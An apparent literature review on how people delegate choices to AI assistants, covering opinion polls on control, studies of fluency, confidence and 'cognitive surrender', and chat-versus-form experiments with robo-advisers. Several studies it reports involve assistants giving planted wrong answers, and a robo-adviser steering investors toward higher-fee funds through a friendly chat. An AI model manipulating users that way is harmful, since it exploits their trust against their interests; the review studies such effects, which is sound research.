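Neither the scale nor the question specifies who has the final choice. H3, for example, describes equal partners but not what happens when they disagree. In recorded interviews, 28.0% of the workers voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45.0% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, 23.0% the loss of their jobs, and 16.3% its lack of human qualities. Some of the last group, which made up fewer than one in twenty of all the workers, said they wanted to keep control over decisions. As in the open answers about everyday tasks, people seldom volunteered that they wanted the right to decide.

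### Control over what?

When pollsters ask, most US adults say they want more control over AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. In it, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure. In the same survey, 73% were willing to let AI help at least a little with their day-to-day activities, though only 13% would let it help a lot.

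The question behind the 61% covers much more than assistants, although the figure is a natural one to cite as evidence that people want the final choice. People also encounter AI through employers, banks, search engines and social media, often without having chosen it. Someone who wants to switch off the AI summaries above her search results counts towards the 61%, as does someone who wants to approve every payment an agent makes.

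In June 2026, Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that US adults were generally open to AI for administrative and medical tasks but largely did not want it to work without human review. People were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. For tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable. The human reviewer would usually be a doctor or an insurer's employee, so a patient who insists on human review wants a person to make the final choice but does not necessarily want to make it herself.

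In August, Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reported a Pew finding that 53% of US adults felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare.

### Four ways to ask about shopping

Shopping agents make choices that users would otherwise make themselves. Several companies surveyed consumers about these agents in 2026, and the results look contradictory. In August, ConsumerAffairs reported a survey for the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of US consumers said they would let an AI buy something without approving the transaction themselves. In November, IT-Online reported a finding from the digital identity company Signicat that 69% of European consumers were uncomfortable letting an AI make purchases for them.

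Two other surveys also used different wordings. Gartner, a business research firm, asked about purchase decisions, IT-Online reported. Okta, which sells software for logins and access permissions, asked about final decisions and routine tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*.

| Company | Respondents | What the AI would do | Result |
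|---|---|---|---|
| Croud | Over 2,000 in the US | Buy something without approval of that transaction | 69% would allow it |
| Signicat | European consumers | Make purchases on their behalf | 69% uncomfortable |
| Signicat | European consumers | Make a small purchase, or a high-value one | 19% and 8% would trust it |
| Gartner | 322 in the US | Make the purchase decision for everyday goods | At most 11% willing |
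| Okta | North American consumers | Make final decisions and act, or handle routine tasks | 37% ready |

The same person could truthfully give answers that seem to conflict. Amazon's shopping assistant can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Suppose a woman sets it to buy her usual coffee below 10 dollars. She doesn't approve the transaction when it happens, so she belongs with Croud's 69%. But she chose the coffee and the price herself, so she could also tell Gartner that she wouldn't let an AI make the purchase decision. And if she dislikes the idea of an AI spending her money on anything else, she could tell Signicat that she is uncomfortable.

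The word "something" also makes Croud's question easy to agree with, because a respondent who would let an AI reorder only washing powder still counts as agreeing. Signicat asked about purchases in general, and about comfort rather than permission. People may allow a purchase without feeling comfortable about it, or feel comfortable with one they wouldn't allow.

The ability to step in seems to matter to people. According to Help Net Security, more than half of Okta's respondents were willing to let an AI act in most of the uses it listed if they could approve or undo the action. This result is only loosely comparable with the 37%, which is for a general statement rather than specific uses. It also combines approval beforehand with correction afterwards, so designers can't learn from it which of the two people want. When Signicat asked what would make people more comfortable with an AI that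 opens a financial product for them, 39% cited keeping final approval and 32% cited being able to override the AI at any point. Some of the rest may have been comfortable already, and others may have rejected the idea under any conditions.

All four companies sell to businesses that are deciding what to do about shopping agents. Croud sells marketing services to brands, and a public that is open to AI shopping gives those brands a reason to hire it. Signicat and Okta sell tools for checking who is acting and with what permission, and their results suggest that customers want such checks. The answers may still be true, but the companies chose which questions to ask and which figures to promote.

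The surveys also covered different people, countries and months. Croud's announcement gave no detailed field dates or margin of error, and the report of Signicat's survey gives no sample size. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to randomly assign the different questions within one sample. Until then, these figures illustrate how much framing can matter but are poor estimates of how many people would use a shopping agent.

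### From answers to behaviour

Hypothetical answers are probably more reliable for ranking tasks than for predicting how many people will delegate a given task. If respondents exaggerate their caution or enthusiasm, they are likely to do so for every task, which leaves the order unchanged. Wheeler and colleagues strengthened their ranking by asking each person the same questions about all nine domains. Other surveys found similar patterns with different wording. Lubars and Tan found weaker preferences for automation in tasks that need creativity or social skills. Shao and colleagues found that workers in the arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1% of their tasks, compared with 46.1% across all occupations.

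The level of demand is harder to predict, partly because survey respondents risk no money on their answers, whereas people in the control premium experiments could lose money by insisting on deciding. Wheeler and colleagues also asked their respondents what they would pay for an automated version of each task as a one-time service. The median was 10 dollars, more than a quarter of the answers were zero, and one was 200,000 dollars. Travel, which people most wanted to automate, had a median of only 5 dollars.

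What people say they want can also differ from how they use AI. Shao and colleagues compared their results with usage records from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of its use. They take this as a sign of unmet need. It could also mean that these occupations are small, or that people who say they want a task automated don't go looking for a tool.

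*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Yet Gottfried and colleagues report that the share who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of that question changed in between. People can worry about a technology and still use it, so a poll about concern is weak evidence of what they will delegate.

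The main question in the 2026 survey of everyday tasks asked people to imagine an AI that could do the task completely. Wheeler and colleagues warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Someone who would give such an AI "a lot" of her travel booking might take it all back after it books one ticket to the wrong airport, or delegate more after a run of correct bookings. Even if people consistently want to approve an AI's actions, only records of approvals in actual use can show how carefully they read the twentieth request of the day.

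## How fluent, confident answers affect checking and judgement

One explanation of why people accept fluent answers without checking them has four steps:

1. Text that is easy to process feels familiar and true.
2. That feeling raises the reader's confidence in the answer.
3. A confident reader has less urge to check.
4. She adopts the answer as her own.

A traveller who reads "The 07:15 is direct and includes a cabin bag" understands it easily, feels sure of it, and pays without opening the airline's baggage page. Psychologists studied parts of this sequence long before chatbots existed, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

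### From easy reading to an unchecked answer

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily someone takes in information. It describes the reader's experience, whereas the fluency of an assistant's writing is a property of the text. Well-formed sentences are usually easy to process, but so are sentences in large print or on a familiar subject.

The best-known evidence that statements seem truer when they are easier to process comes from studies of repetition. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that people find a sentence easier to process the second time and mistake that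 ease for truth. Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition made falsehoods seem truer even to people who knew the correct fact.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz varied how easy statements were to read, without repeating them. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. The effect was small, and colour contrast is very different from good prose.

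The closest classic work on how confidence affects checking is about people's own answers. In *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem and say how right it felt, then let them reconsider. Answers that came quickly felt more right, and people spent less time reconsidering answers that felt right. An assistant's answers may affect people the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

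Ease of reading seems to influence what people believe more reliably than how hard they think. Alter and colleagues reported in *Overcoming Intuition* (2007) that people solved more trick problems when the print was hard to read, apparently because the difficulty made them think harder. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), by Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect.

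Researchers have since tested parts of the chain with language models. They have varied the wording of answers and measured confidence, and they have shown that people adopt wrong answers. The experiments below don't measure how easy people found the text to process, so they don't test the whole chain.

### The same answer in different words

Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), varied how long a model's explanations were and how much certainty they expressed, while keeping its answers the same. Participants read the model's answers to questions and judged how likely each one was to be correct. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

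Suppose that when an AI's explanations are short, a reader rates its right answers 70% likely to be correct and its wrong answers 60%. When the explanations are long, her ratings rise to 80% and 70%. She is more confident, but the gap is still ten points, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Koch takes this as evidence that fluency and length together give an answer false authority. But a longer explanation takes more work to read, so the effect of length may not come from ease. Readers may treat length as a sign of expertise, or the extra sentences may contain reasons that sound convincing. The experiment is good evidence that wording can raise confidence in an answer without making the answer more accurate, but weaker evidence that processing fluency is the cause.

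People can rely less on an AI when it expresses uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

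A hedge helps only if it appears when the answer is doubtful. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that models rarely expressed uncertainty on their own, even when wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tried to solve this by matching each answer's wording to the probability the model assigned to it. People's confidence then came closer to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

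Koch describes a later randomised experiment, from 2025, in which Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was no longer present, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues still list poorly calibrated confidence among the main problems with using hedging to reduce overreliance.

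Hedging is different from a lack of fluency. "I'm not sure" tells readers how reliable an answer is, and those who then rely on the answer less have understood the hedge. To show that fluency has an effect of its own, a researcher would have to compare smooth and clumsy answers that express the same certainty.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people let an assistant overrule their own reasoning, which confidence ratings don't show. In its three experiments, with 1,372 participants, most participants could consult an assistant, but all typed the final answer themselves. Shaw and Nave were looking for what they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one task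 but still directs the reasoning.

The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each participant had seven such problems, usually with a GPT-4o chat window beside them. A hidden instruction made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

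Shaw and Nave varied the accuracy of the answers but gave both right and wrong ones a confident rationale, so their experiments can't show how much the writing contributed to surrender. Their theory predicts more surrender when answers are fluent, but they list fluency as a probable influence and did not test it.

The table shows the percentage of problems that participants answered correctly.

| Experiment and condition | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
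|---|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the second experiment, the last two columns cover only the 315 of 485 participants who opened the chat at least twice, which makes the contrast look larger than in the other rows. The first and third experiments include everyone with access, even people who never used it.

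Participants in the first experiment opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some participants would have made the same mistake by themselves. People without an assistant got 54% of the problems wrong, and the tempting answer is the usual mistake on such problems. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the assistant changed people's answers.

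Access to the assistant also raised confidence. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence at an average of 77.0 out of 100 with the assistant and 65.3 without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about each problem separately, average confidence was 82.2 with the assistant and 77.5 without it, and whether the assistant was right again made no detectable difference. More confident answers were still more often correct.

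In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and were told after every answer whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

However, pay and feedback didn't reduce the loss of accuracy when the assistant was wrong. With them, participants were 19 percentage points less accurate with a wrong assistant than with no assistant, compared with 12 points without them. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the assistant in this experiment, but it suggests that incentives improved people's reasoning in general more than they protected them from bad advice.

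Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and in the first experiment those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The trust questions came after the problems, so working on the problems may have affected how much trust participants reported. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that structured reasoning tasks demonstrate the effect clearly but don't fully show how people use AI. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, accept that the theory captures something important but dispute the framework around it and propose another. The accuracy figures don't depend on which framework is right.

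### Admitting ignorance

Everyone had to answer in those experiments, but in ordinary life people can also decide that they don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that writers rarely mention online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer.

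The first experiment used the live model. The others showed people wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. These answers appeared on request in most experiments and automatically in the last. The table gives the share of questions on which people withheld an answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | No AI | AI advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
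| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Repeating the assistant's guess carried no penalty when no money was at stake, but it meant that people gave up answers they would have got right. Across the last three experiments, with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2%. In the second experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

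When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept their money if they declined to answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people with AI advice got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, which implies an average loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, which implies an average loss of about half a cent.

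Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI advice to weaken the effect of the stakes on withholding, but found no sign that it did. The stakes made people request advice less often (4.53 times in six questions, down from 5.27, in the third experiment) and raised accuracy among those who had access to advice. Evidently, people could use more of their own judgement when they had a reason to.

The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but they say they haven't tested this. People may instead trust the AI, or find it easier to commit to an answer once they have one in front of them.

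### Fluent, or usually right?

People may follow a fluent assistant simply because such assistants are usually right. A person who gets 46% of trick problems right and believes that a chatbot gets 95% right has good reason to copy its answers, whatever its writing style. She will then copy its errors too, and an experimenter who has secretly planted errors will record this as overreliance.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design excludes this explanation because the advice was nearly always wrong. But their participants didn't know that. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly when the researchers tested them, so a participant could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films. The design shows that following the advice was harmful, but not that it was unreasonable.

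The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is a better test, because people could learn that the assistant made mistakes. They did reject more of its wrong answers afterwards, as one would expect if reliance depends on the assistant's record. Shaw and Nave emphasise that many people still followed wrong answers, but that can be sensible too. If a participant has seen the assistant get 19 out of 20 answers right in the past, and then sees it get three out of six wrong, it has still been right 22 times out of 26. That is 85%, well above the 64% that people in her group managed by themselves. Pay and feedback were also introduced together, so we can't tell which of them made people more careful.

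An experiment that separates the two explanations would have to vary wording independently of correctness, and also control what participants believe about the assistant's record. It could work like this:

1. The researchers write a smooth and a clumsy version of every answer, right or wrong, with the same claims, reasons, length and expressed certainty.
2. They assign the versions at random, so that smooth answers are correct exactly as often as clumsy ones.
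3. Participants first complete a long practice round with feedback, in which they learn how often the assistant is right and that smooth answers are no better.
4. The researchers then record whether participants open a source, as well as what they answer and how sure they are.

If people rely only on the assistant's record of accuracy, they should adopt fluently worded errors as often as clumsily worded ones. If they adopt 60% of the fluent errors and 45% of the clumsy ones, fluency accounts for the difference. The researchers could also measure how much the record matters by giving different groups assistants with different accuracy rates.

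The practice round is necessary because good writing may once have been useful evidence of knowledge. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) trace the use of language as a sign of thought from Descartes to Turing, and argue that language models have broken the practical link between language and thought. Someone who learned from human advisers that clear writers tend to know their subject may apply the same rule to a chatbot. She would then rely on fluent answers because of an outdated rule about evidence, rather than because they feel easy to read. Practice with fluent and clumsy answers of equal quality should weaken that rule more than it weakens the feeling of ease.

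Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and certainty for a fixed answer, while Shaw and Nave varied correctness and kept the style the same. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) includes an experiment that randomly presented the same kind of advice as bullet points or as prose, but it doesn't report how the two formats compared. The evidence is strong that people adopt wrong answers from assistants and moderately good that wording affects their confidence. It doesn't yet show how much fluency adds once people know an assistant's record.

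### Do people check?

The same experiment is one of the few to measure checking in an everyday task. Colombatto and colleagues asked 200 US adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and let them request a plan from an AI. The researchers had secretly removed one key step from each AI plan. Participants requested a plan for 81% of the events, and 53% of the plans they then submitted were more than 80% similar to the AI's by a standard measure of text similarity.

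Only 15% of the plans written with the advice included the step that the advice left out, compared with 30% of those written without it. People chose whether to ask for advice, so those who asked may have been worse planners to begin with. Their plans still covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the other plans, so the advice helped them even though most overlooked the gap in it.

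If the four-step account is right, more confident people should have checked less and missed the step more often. But neither people's confidence in themselves nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they included it. A modest link could have gone unnoticed because so few plans contained the step. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues assigned advice at random to 300 people and found that it raised their confidence in both the AI and their own planning. The two experiments support the claim that advice makes people more confident, but they don't show that the added confidence is why people fail to check.

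People sometimes doubt a chatbot's false answer and accept it anyway. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who used more of the misinformation in their work tended to copy whole passages and to skip reading the task at the start. Some hesitated over a false answer but checked it by asking the same chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted what it said. The researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that were hard to meet without it, so people may have relied on it more than they would at home.

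Other users say they check answers even when they have no doubts about them. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of whom used one daily. While 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The two answers were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. One respondent reported usually trusting the chatbot's response but always checking it. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do routinely, rather than because they expect a particular mistake.

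If checking is a habit, the third step of the chain fails for these users, because they check whether or not they feel sure. But the evidence is thin. Respondents were mostly young computing and engineering students, and they reported their own trust and checking through one question each. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is compatible with either no link or a modest one. Koch also cites a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported thinking less critically when they trusted the AI more, and more critically when they were confident in their own abilities.

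Respondents to Pyae's survey were also selective about what they check, with 68% saying they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Pyae didn't ask how they verify it. Someone who opens the airline's baggage page and someone who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" could both truthfully say they double-check, but only the first has consulted an independent source.

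## Does conversation make people hand over the choice itself?

People can hand a decision to an assistant before or after they see what it proposes. A traveller delegates if she lets the assistant book a flight without knowing which one it will pick, and she accepts a suggestion if she sees the 07:15 flight and agrees to it. When she delegates, she can judge only the assistant, using evidence such as its record and how it has talked to her, but when she accepts a suggestion she can also judge the flight. An assistant's manner could therefore affect one act and not the other. Experiments in which every participant reads the assistant's answer before giving their own measure only acceptance.

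### Delegating and accepting in the same people

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both delegating and accepting in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two of 16 AI agents as teammates before each round. The agents had nicknames such as "Magicarp", so players had to learn from the games which were good. The 24 matches produced 387 decisions about delegating and 1,440 about accepting.

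Teams made their delegation decisions while a moderator read quiz questions aloud, with clues running from hard to easy. Whoever buzzed first had to answer at once. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. AI teammates could buzz without asking anyone, but a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent buzzed early and answered "Willy Wonka", stating that it was 90% confident. The correct answer was Christ, and someone immediately asked to mute the agent.

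On other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions here, so a team could stop an agent from acting but keep using its advice.

Teams used different evidence to decide whether to let an agent play and whether to accept its suggestions. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team let it play, and teams muted agents up to 30% more on topics that AI handles badly, such as music. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for accepting suggestions. Teams cited agreement between AIs in 54.8% of these decisions and their own knowledge in 35.0%, but an explanation in only 4.4% and a confidence score in 2.2%.

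But people don't always know what sways them. In a statistical comparison, players tended to pick explanations that contained quotations or were worded like the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

Players made mistakes in both acts. The researchers estimate that muting their agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but that 73% of the mutings came later than the best moment. In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one in 1.5% of cases. But when an AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed 60.7% of the opportunities to correct it.

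The 1.5% is much lower than the four in five wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants followed, but these players were experts who had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and two agents could contradict each other. The figure also leaves out cases in which a team had no correct answer to lose. According to the preprint, teams had no answer or lacked confidence in theirs about half of the time. They adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of those cases, and the AI was right in 73.4%.

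Nobody varied how the agents talked. The tournament therefore can't show whether a friendlier agent would have escaped muting for longer.

### A warm chatbot with a search engine beside it

Freire and colleagues distinguish the humanlike cues that designers build into an assistant from anthropomorphism, the user's tendency to see human qualities in a machine. A user may hear a warm voice and still treat the assistant as a tool.

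In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers while keeping the information the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right for three questions and wrong for three. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a friendly offer to explore the topic further at the end. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

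The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its wrong answer (p = 0.030). By this estimate, someone who follows a neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would follow a warm one's about two-thirds of the time. When right and wrong answers were combined, the effect was smaller and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.077).

The safer reading of Yazan and colleagues' results is that warmth may make people agree a little more with whatever a chatbot tells them. The researchers stress warmth's effect when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect when it was right was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because some who rejected its answer picked another wrong one.

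Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, which suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had before the task. But they asked about it only afterward, so six rounds with a chatbot that was wrong half the time may have changed it.

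The experiment has other weak points. Many people dropped out on learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may care less about privacy than most. The neutral chatbot scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so the contrast was modest. Participants also had no option to let the chatbot answer for them, so the results concern acceptance rather than delegation.

### A chat in place of a form

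Financial advice offers better evidence on handing over a decision. A robo-adviser is a program that uses a customer's answers about their finances and appetite for risk to propose an investment portfolio, which it can also manage. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) compared robo-advisers that used a web form with ones that used a chat window. The questions and their order were the same. In most of the experiments, the chat version also used emoticons and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!"

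| What people did | Form | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of their stake they let the adviser manage | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Let it manage the whole stake | 7.8% | 19.4% |
| Accepted a portfolio that contradicted their own risk profile | 40.0% | 73.4% |

The first two rows come from an investment game with 309 people. Each received 100,000 virtual coins and a proposed portfolio, and decided how many coins to let the adviser manage. One participant, chosen at random, received 1% of any gains in real money. This is close to delegation, but participants had already seen the portfolio. They also couldn't invest the coins themselves, and coins they held back earned nothing. Handing over more coins may therefore reflect a greater willingness to take risks as well as to let the machine decide.

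The third row shows acceptance rates from an experiment in which 154 investors were offered the opposite of the portfolio their questionnaire answers indicated. A cautious person, for example, was offered a portfolio heavy in stocks. A questionnaire can't fully establish what someone wants, and some investors may have had good reasons to accept. But both groups answered the same questionnaire, so the gap of 33 percentage points between them must come from the interface.

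Warning people that the system might serve the company's interests didn't reliably remove the effect. In a fourth experiment, with 259 investors, the adviser presented 30% as the ideal share of actively managed funds, then recommended a larger share with a higher annual fee. Form users ended up at about 33% with or without the warning. Chat users ended up at 44.0% without it and 39.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

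Hildebrand and Bergner attribute these results to affective trust, the feeling that an adviser is warm and caring, as opposed to the judgement that it is competent. In their first experiment, this trust averaged 3.27 out of 7 for the form, 3.90 for a plain chat and 4.37 for a chat with social cues. Taking turns seemed to build some trust even without social cues. They didn't test the two kinds of chat separately when they measured what people did with their money, so we don't know how much of that effect comes from friendliness.

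People may also look at fewer alternatives in a chat. In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to find a student home in the Dutch city of Delft, using either a chat or a web form. The system recommended a house, and participants could submit it or look through the full list. For half the participants, the system always recommended a wrong house. Chat users looked at the full list in 51% of searches and form users in 79%. Chat users chose the right house in 54% of searches and form users in 58%. With the faulty system, chat users chose the right house in 42% of searches and form users in 53%, a gap that chance could produce in a sample this size.

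Chat users did notice bad advice. They opened the full list in 65% of searches when the recommendations were wrong and 38% when they were right, and they trusted the faulty system less. Form users rated their trust in the system at about 2.4 out of 5 whether it was right or wrong. The form itself may have lowered their trust, in which case Gupta and colleagues compared a decent chat with a poor form.

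Newer comparisons don't favour chat so clearly. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), eight people had more confidence in a chatbot, eight had more in a dashboard and four had confidence in both. Neither interface was better overall. The appeal of chat may also fade with practice. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites research in which people who repeatedly made the same kind of decision came to value natural language less as they mastered a graphical interface.

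There is less evidence about voices and faces. *How Artificial Attention Shapes Human Intention*, from the German market research institute NIM, describes an experiment comparing a human financial adviser, a talking robot with a humanlike face and a text-based website. People trusted the robot less than the human, but they were more likely to choose a machine-managed investment with the robot than with the website. The robot differed from the website in voice, face and dialogue, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of voice. Gupta and colleagues also mention research on self-driving cars in which people trusted a spoken interface about as much as a touchscreen but were more satisfied with speech.

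### Why a humanlike manner might backfire

A humanlike assistant could gain authority because people feel it understands them, or because they forgive it more easily. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was more humanlike. In a setting like the quiz tournament, such forgiveness might make a team slower to mute a bad agent.

Conversation could also make people less likely to hand over the choice. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, as well as Hüholt and Szech, found that people delegated more readily to an AI than to another person. If AI appeals to people partly because it is impersonal, a name and a personality could reduce that appeal. People who want to make their own decisions may also object more to a companion that says "I've picked the best one for you" than to a search page that lists the same flight first.

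Privacy could matter too. A chatty assistant that asks who the traveller is visiting in Lisbon may seem to pry, while entering a maximum price in a form feels routine. Wheeler and colleagues found no such link in their survey, but they didn't vary how an assistant asked questions.

Finally, people can negotiate in a conversation. A traveller who sees one flight on a form can only accept or reject it, but in a chat she can say that 07:15 is too early and ask what a later flight would cost. She would accept fewer first proposals and have more influence on the booking.

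These arguments are mostly untested. The experiment on warmth offers only weak evidence. Seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerful and enthusiastic manner.

### Stating preferences in a conversation

Dialogue has a real advantage in letting people bargain. A form has fields for the date and the price, but probably none for "I'd pay 40 euros more to avoid changing planes, unless the connection is in Madrid, where I could see my brother". If the traveller says this and the assistant acts on it, her judgement has shaped the booking before she sees any flight. She may then approve the proposal within two seconds and still have real authority, because the assistant would have proposed a different flight if she had wanted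 something else.

In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, such a conversation makes the assistant's favourite flight a better match for the traveller. The earlier example assumed that the favourite was worth 90% of the best flight, so approving it unread yielded 81 euros. Without the conversation, the favourite might be worth only 70%, and approving it unread would yield 63 euros. Travellers may therefore check rarely because the conversation was good, rather than because they have lost control.

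The experiments comparing chat with forms barely test this advantage. Hildebrand and Bergner asked both groups the same questions, so the chat collected no more information about its users than the form did, although users trusted the chat more. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a list of preferences to satisfy.

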